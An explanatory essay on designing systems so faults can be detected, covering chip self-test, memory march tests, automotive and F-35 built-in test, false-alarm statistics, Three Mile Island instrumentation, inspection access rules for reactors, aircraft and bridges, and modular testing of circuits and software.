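A self-test that uses random patterns can easily miss a fault in an AND gate with 20 inputs. To expose an output stuck at 0, a pattern must set all 20 inputs to 1. A random pattern sets each input to 1 half the time, so the chance of setting all 20 is 2^−20, or about 1 in a million. A self-test with 100,000 patterns would catch the fault about 9% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 3.1 million patterns. Shifting them through chains of 100 cells at 100 MHz takes roughly 3 seconds.

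Breuer warns that random patterns usually test programmable logic arrays incompletely, because these arrays contain AND gates with many inputs.

The remedy is a test point that forces ten of the gate's inputs to 1 during part of the test. The fault then shows whenever the other ten inputs all happen to be 1, which has a 1 in 1,024 (2^−10) chance for each pattern. About 3,100 patterns give a 95% chance of catching it, roughly a thousandth of the number needed without the test point.

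Forcing ten of the inputs also hides faults on those lines. A designer can add a second test point for the other ten inputs and switch on only one at a time, so that each half can be tested while the other is forced. If the gate consists of two ten-input AND gates that feed a two-input one, each test point needs only one OR gate, on the output of the half it overrides. Each OR gate slows its path slightly in normal use.

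Designers can also change the patterns instead of the circuit. If the generator sets each input to 1 with probability 15/16, all 20 inputs are 1 in about 27% of patterns. But a gate that reacts only when all its inputs are 0 is then practically untestable, so the generator has to switch between probability settings. Another method stores a few starting values, chosen by software, that each make the generator produce a pattern needed to detect a particular fault. This takes some storage but doesn't change the normal signal paths.

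### Memory

Large memory arrays usually sit outside the scan chains and have their own kinds of faults. Lam describes faults in which switching one memory cell also switches its neighbours. A test that writes a value to each cell and immediately reads it back can miss these faults, because the error appears in another cell.

Memory self-test therefore uses *march tests*, which go through all the addresses in a fixed order and do the same few operations at each. A widely used one, March C−, works as follows:

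1. Write 0 to every cell.
2. Going up through the addresses, read each cell, expecting 0, then write 1.
3. Going up again, read each cell, expecting 1, then write 0.
4. Going down, read each cell, expecting 0, then write 1.
5. Going down again, read each cell, expecting 1, then write 0.
6. Read every cell, expecting 0.

If changing cell 5 from 0 to 1 also sets cell 6 to 1, the first upward pass of March C− detects the fault, because it writes 1 to cell 5 and then reads 1 from cell 6 instead of 0. If the change sets cell 4 to 1 instead, that pass misses the fault because cell 4 already holds a 1. The downward pass detects it because it reaches cell 5 before cell 4. March C− does not reliably detect faults that appear only when several neighbouring cells hold a particular combination of values.

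The test performs ten operations per address. A memory of about a million bits, arranged in 16,384 words of 64 bits, needs 163,840 operations, which take 1.6 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The expected result of each read is known, so the circuit can compare the data with it directly and needs no signature. The circuit also identifies which address failed, and many chips use this to switch in a spare row of cells. The test overwrites the memory, so it runs at start-up or after the system has copied the contents elsewhere.

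### Self-test in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for hardware safety. It grades safety requirements from A to D according to how severe the possible harm is, how often drivers are exposed to the situation and how well they could control it. For grade D, which typically covers functions such as steering, at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware should come from faults that can cause harm directly without a safety mechanism catching them. For grade B, the target is at most 10%.

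The standard leaves the choice of mechanism to the designer. For faults that could quickly become dangerous, a common choice is *lockstep*, in which two processor cores run the same program and a comparator raises an alarm if their results differ. A self-test that runs only at start-up would not catch these faults in time. If a steering fault becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds, for example, the system has to detect it and respond within that time.

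Start-up tests are more useful for faults in the safety mechanisms themselves. If the lockstep comparator fails silently, the car drives normally until a core also fails, and then no alarm sounds. ISO 26262 calls such hidden faults *latent* and sets a separate limit for them, which for grade D is 10% of the remaining failure rate. At start-up, a self-test can feed the comparator two different values and check that it raises the alarm.

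Some systems also test themselves while running. Software moves the work off one processor core, saves the core's state, runs the logic self-test and restores the core. Data centre operators run tests in service to find processors that have begun to give wrong results.

A self-test also shares parts with the system it checks. If the power supply or clock fails, the test circuit may not be able to report anything, so a missing result has to count as a failure. Car makers handle this with a *watchdog*, a separate timer that resets the processor or triggers a safe response if an expected signal does not arrive in time.

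### Built-in test in military aircraft

Combat aircraft carry many electronic units that maintainers can swap at the flight line, and a built-in test that identifies the faulty one saves hours of work. The US Department of Defense tried to make contractors design for such tests in MIL-STD-2165, a 1985 standard on testability programs for electronic equipment. It required contractors to plan the work, set testability requirements, analyse the design against them as it developed, and demonstrate the result. It also included a weighted checklist for judging a design before it was built. The main measures were the fraction of faults that tests detect, the fraction they trace to one replaceable unit or a small group of units, and the rate of false alarms. Each contract set the required values. In 1995 the department turned the standard into a handbook, which offers only guidance.

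A low false-alarm rate is much harder to demonstrate than fault detection. An engineer can disconnect a wire and see within minutes whether the built-in test detects the fault. But to show with 95% confidence that an aircraft averages no more than one false alarm per 50 hours, testers need about 150 hours in realistic conditions with no false alarms. They often get this evidence only after the design is final.

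The F-35, the main American strike fighter, has a poor record with built-in testing. The Spokesman-Review reported in November 2024 that the aircraft's system for automatically diagnosing faults sent one false alarm per hour, against a requirement of one per 50 hours. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had completed a classified report on the F-35 that February. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) reports that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted version through a freedom-of-information request.

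That figure is probably several years old. According to a declassified annex, DOT&E (2024), the reliability results of the initial operational test come from flights between December 2018 and September 2019. The annex also describes how squadron servers on the ground do part of the diagnosis using data from the aircraft, so software outside the aircraft may have contributed to the problem.

Project On Government Oversight's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* adds that the aircraft met only one of its availability, reliability and maintainability requirements in that test. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, replied that almost 90% of F-35 components perform better than required. Both can be true, since a wrong diagnosis may lead maintainers to remove a working component. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's report on fiscal year 2024, confirms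 that repair sites found no failure in some of the removed parts. It lists incorrect aircraft diagnostics, poor training and maintainers' mistakes among the possible causes, but does not say how much each contributed.

The latest report, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covers the year to September 2025 and gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem has improved. It also describes the opposite problem, in which real faults go unrecorded. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance information system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them, so the published reliability figures understate the instability.

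According to the 2024 report, pilots leave resets out because recording them by hand is cumbersome and the services' policy is to rely on an automated process that cannot yet record them. At that time only proprietary tools used by the contractor's engineers could identify the resets. DOT&E has now recommended automatic logging in four successive annual reports. The lesson for someone who specifies built-in test is that an event that matters in service needs an automatic record that the customer can read, and the contract has to name it.

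### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault, the built-in test detects 95% of faults, and 1% of sound flights raise an alarm. Out of 100,000 flights, 100 have a fault and 99,900 do not:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
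| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

About 9% of the alarms are real (95 of 1,094), so a maintainer who checks every alarm will find nothing about ten times for every fault found. Only 5 of the 98,906 flights without an alarm have a fault, so the absence of an alarm lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

Better detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. If the test caught every fault, 100 of 1,099 alarms would be real, which is still about 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% of sound flights to 0.1% would raise the share to 49%. This requires each test to have a very low false alarm rate, because an aircraft runs many tests. If 200 tests each raise a false alarm once in 20,000 flights, together they cause false alarms on about 1% of flights.

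The same calculation applies to the F-35 figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a real fault occurs once every 10 hours and the system always detects it. In 50 hours, the system would raise 5 real alarms. At the required rate it would also raise 1 false alarm, so 83% of alarms would be real. At the reported rate it would raise 50 false alarms, and the share of real ones would again be 9%. Crews and maintainers who see so many false alarms have good reason to start ignoring alarms, including the real ones.

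The share of alarms that are real also depends on when maintainers run the test. If they run the same test only on aircraft whose pilots have reported trouble, and 1 in 5 of those has a fault, then 1,000 aircraft give 190 real alarms and 8 false ones, so 96% of the alarms are real.

Designers can also require a second test to confirm the first. If the two tests make mistakes independently, 90 of the 100 faults in the table raise an alarm, and only about 10 fault-free flights do, so 90% of alarms are real. However, the number of missed faults rises from 5 to 10. In practice the errors are seldom fully independent, because a single problem such as a loose sensor connector can make both tests wrong.

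A simpler version raises an alarm only if the same reading persists for some time. This filters out brief disturbances, such as a dip in the supply voltage, but also real intermittent faults, which can greatly outnumber permanent ones. Intermittent faults also distort the false-alarm statistics. A unit that fails only when cold and vibrating at altitude may work perfectly on a repair bench, and maintainers may record a correct alarm as a false one.

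## Instruments and inspection access in plants, aircraft and bridges

Like a built-in test, the gauges in a power plant and the inspection panels in an aircraft wing let people check only what the designers chose to measure or leave within reach. Designers usually make these choices years before anyone knows what will go wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators had hundreds of alarms and indicators and still did not realize that the reactor was losing its cooling water.

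### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The plant's reactor heated water under such high pressure that it stayed liquid far above its usual boiling point. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it opened if the pressure rose too far. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped at 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the system's capacity, left the system through the valve and a drain line the operators were using.

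The control panel had a light for this valve, but it showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. If they had known it was still open, they could have stopped the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant installed the light after the relief valve stuck open a year before the accident.

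The operators were also watching the water level in the pressurizer. Normally, a high level there means the reactor has plenty of water. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100. The commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

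The commission also found that the operators' training was poor and their procedures confusing, and it traced the fundamental problems to people and organizations. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so the consequences were not serious. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. Still, the commission says that the Three Mile Island accident would have remained minor if the operators had realized the relief valve was open and had closed the block valve, so a true reading of the relief valve's position might well have been enough.

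### Direct and proxy measurements

The light and the water level were both *proxies*, quantities that people measure in place of the one they care about because the two normally change together. A proxy fails when a fault breaks that link. The signal and the valve's position agree as long as the valve works, so the light was misleading in the situation that had led the plant to install it.

Suppose that a relief valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens. The light gives the same reading whether or not the valve sticks, so after an operator checks the light, the chance that the valve is open is still 1 in 50. If the valve has a position sensor that is wrong 1% of the time, and the sensor shows the valve closed, the chance that it is open falls to about 1 in 5,000.

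A designer can choose where to measure by following the chain of events from the command to the harm:

| Point of measurement | What the reading shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the valve | The controls have told it to close | A stuck valve |
| Position of the valve | Whether the valve has moved | A leak past a closed but worn valve |
| Flow in the discharge pipe | Whether water or steam is escaping | Which valve is open, if several share the pipe |
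| Temperature of the discharge pipe | Whether hot fluid has passed recently | Whether it is still passing |
| Level in the tank that collects the discharge | How much has escaped | Where it came from, if several valves drain there |

Measurements near the end of the chain catch more kinds of fault, but they catch them later and say less about the cause.

Three Mile Island had a thermometer on the relief valve's discharge pipe. One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. Another required operators to close the block valve when the pipe reached 130°F, making 130°F a *trip level*, a value set in advance that requires a specific response. But the relief valve or another valve had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was always hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, testified that he had seen readings of about 198°F before the accident and some just over 200°F. He remembered readings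 of around 230°F during the accident, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Because the plant had kept running with the leak, an alarming reading looked only a little worse than an ordinary one.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

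Sometimes a control room displays the necessary measurements but doesn't do the calculation that combines them. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, which together determine whether it boils. At 550°F, for example, water is liquid at the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch but boils at 1,000. Nothing on the panel compared the two readings, so the operators would have had to work out for themselves that the reactor was boiling while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

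### Getting the reading to someone who can use it

A direct and accurate reading helps only if someone sees it in time. At Three Mile Island, two other valves that should have been open were closed, which cut off the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Each valve had a light that correctly showed it was closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to notice that the valves were closed, although the commission judged that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome.

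Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms ran more than two hours behind and jammed at one point. Several instruments went off scale because their designers had not meant them to track an accident. Much of the useful evidence came from a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, did not require plants to have such a recorder.

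After the accident, the NRC required control rooms to have a reliable indication of whether a relief valve was open or closed. The indication could come from a position detector on the valve or a flow detector in the discharge pipe, so the regulator accepted an indirect measurement as long as a stuck valve would affect it. The NRC also required a console that displays the most important readings together, and instruments that show unambiguously when the core is short of cooling, such as a meter that compares the water's temperature with its boiling point. The NRC's *References and Guidance* also lists a rule for boiling-water reactors on recording the water level in the reactor vessel centrally.

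Later rules follow the same approach. Nuclear plants store used fuel in pools of water, and must now be able to read each pool's water level reliably and remotely, over a wide range, until the fuel has been out of the reactor for five years. The readings are meant to help staff decide what to deal with first in an emergency. During the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, staff could not read the level in a pool that many people feared was running dry.

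### Access as a condition of a reactor licence

Instruments and safety equipment can fail too, so people must be able to test them. For water-cooled power reactors, US law makes this a design requirement through the *General Design Criteria*, the minimum requirements in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Criterion 18 covers electric power systems that are important to safety. It has two parts:

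- The design must allow "appropriate periodic inspection and testing" of the parts that matter most, including the switchboards, the connections, and the wiring and its insulation.
- Operators must be able to test both the individual components, such as power sources, relays and switches, and the systems as a whole. The test of the whole must include the full sequence that brings the systems into operation, under conditions "as close to design as practical". It must also include the transfer of power among the plant's generator, the outside grid and the onsite supply.

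The full sequence matters because an emergency generator that starts when a mechanic presses a button may still fail to start by itself if the relay that should trigger it is broken.

Criterion 21 covers the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. The system must have high reliability and "inservice testability commensurate with the safety functions to be performed". No single failure may disable the protection. Taking any component or channel out of service must not leave fewer working backups than the required minimum, unless the operator can show in some other way that the system is reliable enough. Operators must also be able to test the system periodically while the reactor is running, and to test each channel independently.

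Designers commonly meet these demands with four separate channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down. Operators can take one channel out for testing, and if another then fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. Operators have to test each channel separately because a test of the whole system would pass even with two failed channels, and the next failure would leave the reactor unprotected.

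Neither criterion lists the faults that a test must find or sets a minimum fault coverage. Words such as "appropriate" and "commensurate" leave those decisions to engineering standards and to the NRC's review of each plant. This makes the criteria adaptable, but a plant can follow them closely and still have instruments that are inadequate in an unexpected accident. For example, Criterion 13 requires instruments that cover accident conditions "as appropriate", and the commission found that the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected smaller ones.

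Access is also hard to add later. Nuclear plants must follow newer editions of the engineering code for inspecting vessels and pipes, but the regulations exempt them from the newer "design and access provisions". The other inspection requirements apply only as far as the plant's design, geometry and materials make them practical. If an owner shows that an examination is impractical, the NRC can waive it and impose an alternative. A weld that the original design made inaccessible may therefore remain so for the life of the plant.

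The criteria may soon become less binding. In July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let applicants depart from them without a formal exemption, provided they justify each departure and keep adequate safety margins. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the plan in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expects the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

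### The aircraft rule

For large aeroplanes, section 25.611 of the Federal Aviation Regulations (Title 14), *Accessibility provisions*, requires the manufacturer to provide means to inspect the aircraft, including its principal structural elements and control systems. Maintainers must also be able to replace parts that normally need replacing, and to adjust and lubricate the aircraft as necessary to keep it airworthy.

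The rule also requires the means of inspecting each item to be practicable for that item's inspection interval. A part that maintainers can see only by dismantling the wing might comply if it needs inspection every ten years, but not if it needs inspection every month.

The rule also restricts indirect measurement. Where direct visual inspection is impracticable, the manufacturer may use *nondestructive inspection aids*, such as ultrasound, which can find a crack without cutting the part open. But the manufacturer has to show that the method is effective and put the procedure in the maintenance manual. A similar condition for reactors would have required someone to show that the light at Three Mile Island could reveal a stuck valve.

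The Code of Federal Regulations records amendments to the section in 1970 and 2007, and a separate accessibility rule now covers electrical wiring. The rule for large helicopters, in eCFR's *Inspection provisions*, is simpler: it requires a way to closely examine each part that needs recurring inspection, adjustment or lubrication, and does not mention the inspection interval.

### How often to look, and how independently

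The right inspection interval depends on how long a fault takes to grow from detectable to dangerous. Suppose a crack in a wing becomes visible after 30,000 flights and would break the part after 40,000. Inspecting every 5,000 flights gives maintainers two chances to find it. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks, the two together miss 1%. If ultrasound can find the crack after 18,000 flights, inspecting every 11,000 flights also gives two chances. A more sensitive method can therefore cut the number of inspections by more than half.

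Equipment that stands idle until an emergency can fail without anyone noticing. If a standby generator fails silently about once every 10 years and its owner tests it once a year, each failure stays hidden for six months on average, so the generator is unavailable about 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%.

Tests can also leave faults behind. The valves that cut off the emergency water at Three Mile Island had been closed for a routine test two days before the accident. IChemE attributes the problem to a failure to reset a valve after that test. The commission was less certain, and thought it also possible that someone had closed the valves by mistake later.

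A second generator helps a lot if the two fail independently. With yearly tests, both are then out of service at once only about 0.3% of the time. But if one failure in ten disables both, for example because of contaminated fuel, these shared failures alone put both out of service about 0.5% of the time. More generators of the same kind would not remove this risk, but a backup that works differently might.

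Two other reactor design criteria address this problem. Criterion 22 calls for techniques such as using different kinds of components and operating principles, as far as practical, so that a single cause does not disable every channel. Criterion 24 limits the parts that the protection system can share with the plant's control systems. A faulty sensor shared by both could cause the control system to make a dangerous change and also stop the protection system from detecting it.

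Two inspectors who use the same method and read the same earlier report can also easily miss the same crack. According to one account of the Three Mile Island accident, the question of whether the block valve was closed came up in a telephone call with a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, who was not in the control room. Another account credits a supervisor arriving for the next shift. The commission could not settle who deserved the credit, but both accounts involve someone who had not spent the previous two hours looking at the same panel.

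### Steel that nobody can see

In some structures, an inspector cannot see the parts that need checking. In a *post-tensioned* concrete bridge, steel cables called tendons run through ducts in the concrete. Builders pull the tendons tight to squeeze the concrete, so that it can carry loads that would otherwise crack it. They then usually fill the ducts with cement grout, which bonds the tendons to the concrete and protects them from rust. If the grout has gaps, water and road salt can reach the steel, but an inspector sees only the outside of the concrete.

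The Ynys-y-Gwas bridge in South Wales, built in 1953, collapsed without visible warning in December 1985, with no one on it. Its beams were made of short concrete segments with thin mortar joints between them, and the tendons had corroded where they crossed the joints.

Cracks and sagging give little warning of corrosion in these bridges because the tendons squeeze the concrete harder than the loads pull on it. Suppose that the tendons squeeze the underside of a beam with a stress of 10 units and that the weight of the bridge and its traffic pulls on it with 7. The underside stays in compression, so no crack opens. If corrosion destroys 20% of the steel at a joint, the squeeze there falls to about 8, which is still enough. The joint begins to open only after about 30% of the steel has gone. Until then, the beam sags hardly any more than before, because its stiffness comes mainly from the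 uncracked concrete. Grout also hides the damage, because it grips a broken tendon on either side of the break and the tendon keeps squeezing the rest of the beam.

In September 1992 the UK's Department of Transport stopped commissioning new bridges with grouted tendons until it had reviewed the standards. It lifted the halt in 1996, after the Concrete Society, an industry body, had published new recommendations. These included continuous plastic ducts that builders test for leaks, better grout, full-scale grouting trials and trained crews. The department kept the halt for bridges assembled from precast segments with grouted tendons inside the concrete, because their ducts cross joints like those at Ynys-y-Gwas.

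These terms moved the checking to the construction stage, when builders can still pressurize an empty duct to find leaks, but inspectors could not see the steel in a finished bridge. Relying on these early checks is reasonable if the seal lasts, but an owner who wants to know the condition of the tendons 40 years later needs another way to check them. The main alternative is to run the tendons outside the concrete, often through the hollow interior of the bridge, where inspectors can see them and crews can replace them.

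Another method insulates each tendon electrically from the rest of the bridge and measures the resistance between them. A drop in resistance suggests that water has got through the duct. Owners of existing bridges can attach microphones that pick up the sound of wires breaking, but these cannot show how many wires had broken before the microphones were installed.

Some reactor containment buildings also have post-tensioned concrete walls, and US regulations require owners to inspect the tendons throughout the plant's life. Most American plants of this type pack the tendons in grease instead of grout so that inspectors can pull on the ends and measure the force directly.

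The viaduct over the Polcevera river in Genoa, which opened in 1967, had a similar weakness. Concrete encased the steel cables in its stays, the sloping supports that held up the deck. Part of the viaduct collapsed on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. A commission from Italy's infrastructure ministry initially thought the failure had probably begun in the deck, but in 2020 experts appointed by the court in Genoa concluded that corrosion near the top of one stay had caused it. Defendants in the criminal trial have blamed a hidden construction defect.

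The experts also found that checks and maintenance had been missing or inadequate, so hidden steel was only part of the problem. The motorway operator already knew that the stays could corrode, because in the early 1990s it had found corrosion in the stays of another tower of the same viaduct and had added new steel cables outside the concrete.

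## Dividing a system so that its parts can be tested separately

Designers of electronics and software can often divide a system into parts and leave a way to run each part alone, whereas nobody can take one stay out of a finished viaduct and load it on a test bench. A block of logic with no storage and 32 input lines has 2^32 input patterns, or about 4.3 billion. If the designer can split it into two independent blocks with 16 inputs each, each block has 65,536 patterns and the two together need 131,072. At a million patterns per second, an exhaustive test then takes 0.13 seconds instead of 72 minutes.

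Separate tests are enough only if the parts are independent, meaning that they affect each other only through their *interface*, the set of connections intended for that purpose. Suppose a manufacturing flaw makes a wire in one block touch a wire in another, so that both carry 0 whenever either should. If each block holds its wire at 1 while idle, each passes its own test, because touching a wire that carries 1 changes nothing. The flaw appears only when both blocks work at once. Parts can also affect each other through a shared power supply, heat or, in software, shared memory.

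Dividing a system also creates work. If one block feeds another, the tester needs a way to set and read the signals between them, and has to test the connection as well as the blocks.

### Testing the connections between chips

From the mid-1970s, makers of circuit boards reached those signals by pressing each finished board onto a "bed of nails", a fixture whose pins touched contact points on the board's wiring. The tester looked for breaks and short circuits with the power off and, with the power on, sent test signals to one chip at a time while holding the neighbouring chips in a safe state. Bennetts, Ley and Bales (2022) explain in *IEEE 1149.1 JTAG and Boundary Scan Tutorial* that this stopped working because manufacturers began to mount chips on both sides of a board, with leads so close together that a nail could not reliably hit its target, and to bury wiring in inner layers.

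According to Texas Instruments, electronics companies formed a group in 1985 to solve the problem. The group became the Joint Test Action Group (JTAG), and its solution, *boundary scan*, became the standard IEEE 1149.1 in 1990. Each chip gets a small storage cell between each signal pin and its internal logic, and the cells form a scan chain around the edge of the chip. In normal use, signals pass straight through. In test mode, a cell can capture the value that reaches it, drive a value of its own, or pass its value to the next cell. The tester needs only four extra pins per chip (data in, data out, a clock and a mode selector), plus an optional fifth for reset.

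To test the wires between two chips, the tester shifts values into the output cells of one chip, lets them drive the wires, and reads what the input cells of the other chip have captured. A good choice of values makes this very quick. Suppose that four wires join the chips:

| Wire | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

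Every wire is sent both a 0 and a 1 at some point, so a broken wire that always reads the same value gives at least one wrong reading. Each wire is also sent a different sequence of values. Two wires that touch deliver the same values, so at least one of them must give a wrong reading. For example, if A and C touch and a 0 on either pulls both down, C reads 001 instead of 011. With k patterns there are 2^k − 2 usable sequences, since all 0s and all 1s are excluded, so ten patterns can test up to 1,022 wires.

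The same cells can also send test values into the chip's own logic. McDermott adds that a tester can reach a chip's internal scan chains through the boundary-scan pins, so one connector can serve both purposes. To test a wire, boundary scan needs suitable cells at both ends. Many fast links pass through a capacitor, which blocks a steady 0 or 1. A later standard, IEEE 1149.6, covers these links with modified output cells and special receivers.

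### Wrapping a block inside a chip

The same difficulty also arises inside chips. Chip companies now buy large blocks, such as processors, from outside suppliers and combine them on one chip. The supplier delivers a design, so the buyer has no physical block to test until the whole chip is made, and by then the block's inputs and outputs are deep inside it.

IEEE's *Testability Method for Embedded Core-based Integrated Circuits* (2005), usually called IEEE 1500, addresses this for blocks from different sources, whatever the blocks do. It uses a *wrapper*, a ring of cells around the block that works much like boundary scan around a chip. In inward-facing mode, the wrapper feeds test values to the block and captures its responses. According to Arm, which designs processors for other companies' chips, this isolates the block from the logic outside it and still allows full test coverage of it.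 In outward-facing mode, the wrapper tests the logic outside the block.

A wrapper also has an instruction register and a short bypass that lets test data skip the block. Suppose 20 blocks with 500 wrapper cells each are connected on one serial line. Without bypasses, test data for one block would have to pass through a line of 10,000 cells. If the other 19 blocks each use a one-cell bypass, the line has 519 cells.

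The wrapper takes up less area than its cell count suggests, because designers can often reuse storage cells already at the block's edge. In Arm's example, an input without such a cell needs a dedicated one. IEC's *Standard Testability Method for Embedded Core-based Integrated Circuits* (2007), the international edition of IEEE 1500, also has rules for the test information that comes with a block, including a block that the supplier delivers without a wrapper. The buyer needs this information as much as the cells, because they can't test the block without knowing its correct responses.

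### Choosing where to divide software

Programmers are freer to choose where to divide a system, and can choose badly. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, then lists all the versions alphabetically. "Check every valve" also yields "every valve Check" and "valve Check every", so a reader can look up the line under any of its words.

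The usual approach was to make each processing step a *module*, meaning a part that one person or team could write separately. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifted versions, a third alphabetizes and a fourth prints, with a fifth in charge of the order. All of them work on shared tables in memory. Parnas's alternative was *information hiding*: each module conceals one design decision that might change. A line-storage module, for example, holds the text, and other modules can get at it only by calling functions such as CHAR, which returns a chosen character. Parnas then asked which modules a programmer would have to rewrite if a decision changed:

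| Decision that changes | Modules based on steps | Modules based on hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, alphabetizing and output | Shifting |
| Alphabetizing everything at once | Alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizing |

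Parnas argued from a worked example, a program that he said a good programmer could write in a week or two. He called his view that the information-hiding version was easier to understand a subjective judgement. But the example shows why a program can have many modules and still be hard to test in pieces. To test the step-based alphabetizer alone, a tester has to build tables laid out exactly as the earlier modules would have left them. The information-hiding alphabetizer gets its characters by calling a function, which a tester can supply. The interface to line storage also makes that module controllable and observable, because a tester can set a character through one function and read it back through another without knowing how the module stores it.

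Information hiding slows a program, because the program calls functions constantly. Parnas proposed tools that insert a function's instructions directly where a program uses them, and modern compilers do this routinely. He also admitted that he had specified too much in his design. The specification of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines, which no other module needed, and this ruled out some simpler ways of building the system. A tester who checked everything the specification promised would reject a harmless change to that order.

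### Unit tests and stand-ins

A *unit test* runs one small part of a program alone and compares the result with the expected one. That part usually depends on other parts, which the designer has to make replaceable.

Suppose a program must sound an alarm if a tank stays above 80°C for ten minutes. If the program reads the real thermometer and clock, a tester has to heat a tank and wait. If the programmer instead makes the thermometer and clock replaceable, the test can supply a *stand-in* thermometer that always returns 85 and a stand-in clock that jumps forward ten minutes. The test then takes milliseconds. Another stand-in can imitate a failed sensor, which might take months to occur naturally, and a stand-in alarm can record how many times the program set it off.

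A stand-in can be wrong because programmers build it from what they believe about the real part. If the real thermometer returns −999 when its cable comes loose and the stand-in never does, the alarm program can pass every unit test and still mistake a loose cable for a very cold tank. Programmers can guard against this by writing one set of tests for the thermometer's behaviour and running it on both the stand-in and the real device. Someone still has to test the real parts together, but those tests can concentrate on the connections.

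### Contracts that add up

What a tester needs from an interface is a precise statement of what each side must provide. A *contract* gives the conditions that a part assumes and the results that it guarantees when they hold. Suppose that a tank has a level gauge and a controller that shuts the inlet valve:

- Gauge: if the gauge is between 0 and 60°C, its reading is within 10 litres of the true level.
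- Controller: if the reading is within 20 litres of the true level, the tank never holds more than 980 litres.

The gauge guarantees readings within 10 litres of the true volume, which satisfies the controller's assumption that they are within 20. Together, the two contracts imply that the tank never holds more than 980 litres if the gauge stays between 0 and 60°C. One team can test the gauge and another the controller. The remaining work is to compare the gauge's guarantee with the controller's assumption and check that the readings arrive on time and in litres.

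Suppose a buyer replaces the gauge with a cheaper one accurate only to 30 litres. The new gauge and the controller can both meet their contracts, but the claim about the tank no longer follows from them. Anyone who compares the contracts can see this before installing the gauge. A replacement part is safe if it works in at least the same conditions as the old one and guarantees at least as much.

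When the parts affect each other in a loop, each part's contract can rely on the other's. If the inlet water is hot, for example, the controller's decisions change the temperature of the gauge, and the gauge's accuracy in turn affects the controller. Assuming both contracts in order to prove both would be circular. Engineers can avoid this by showing that both contracts hold at the start, and that if they have held up to any moment, they also hold at the next one.

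Software can check some assumptions while it runs, for example by rejecting a level reading below zero. The designer has to decide what the program does after a rejection.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Once software is in service, its test points are mostly records it is programmed to make. A *log* is a list of events with their times, such as "payment refused, card expired". A *metric* is a number measured repeatedly, such as the orders completed each minute. A *trace* records one request's path through all the parts that handle it, using an identifier that each part copies into its records.

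Suppose orders in an online shop start taking 2.3 seconds instead of 0.3. A metric shows the slowdown and when it began. The trace of one slow order might show 0.1 seconds in the shop's own program, 0.1 in the stock system and 2.1 in the payment system. The payment system's log might then show two failed attempts to reach a bank. Unless the trace and the log shared an identifier, an engineer would have to guess which of thousands of log entries belonged to that order.

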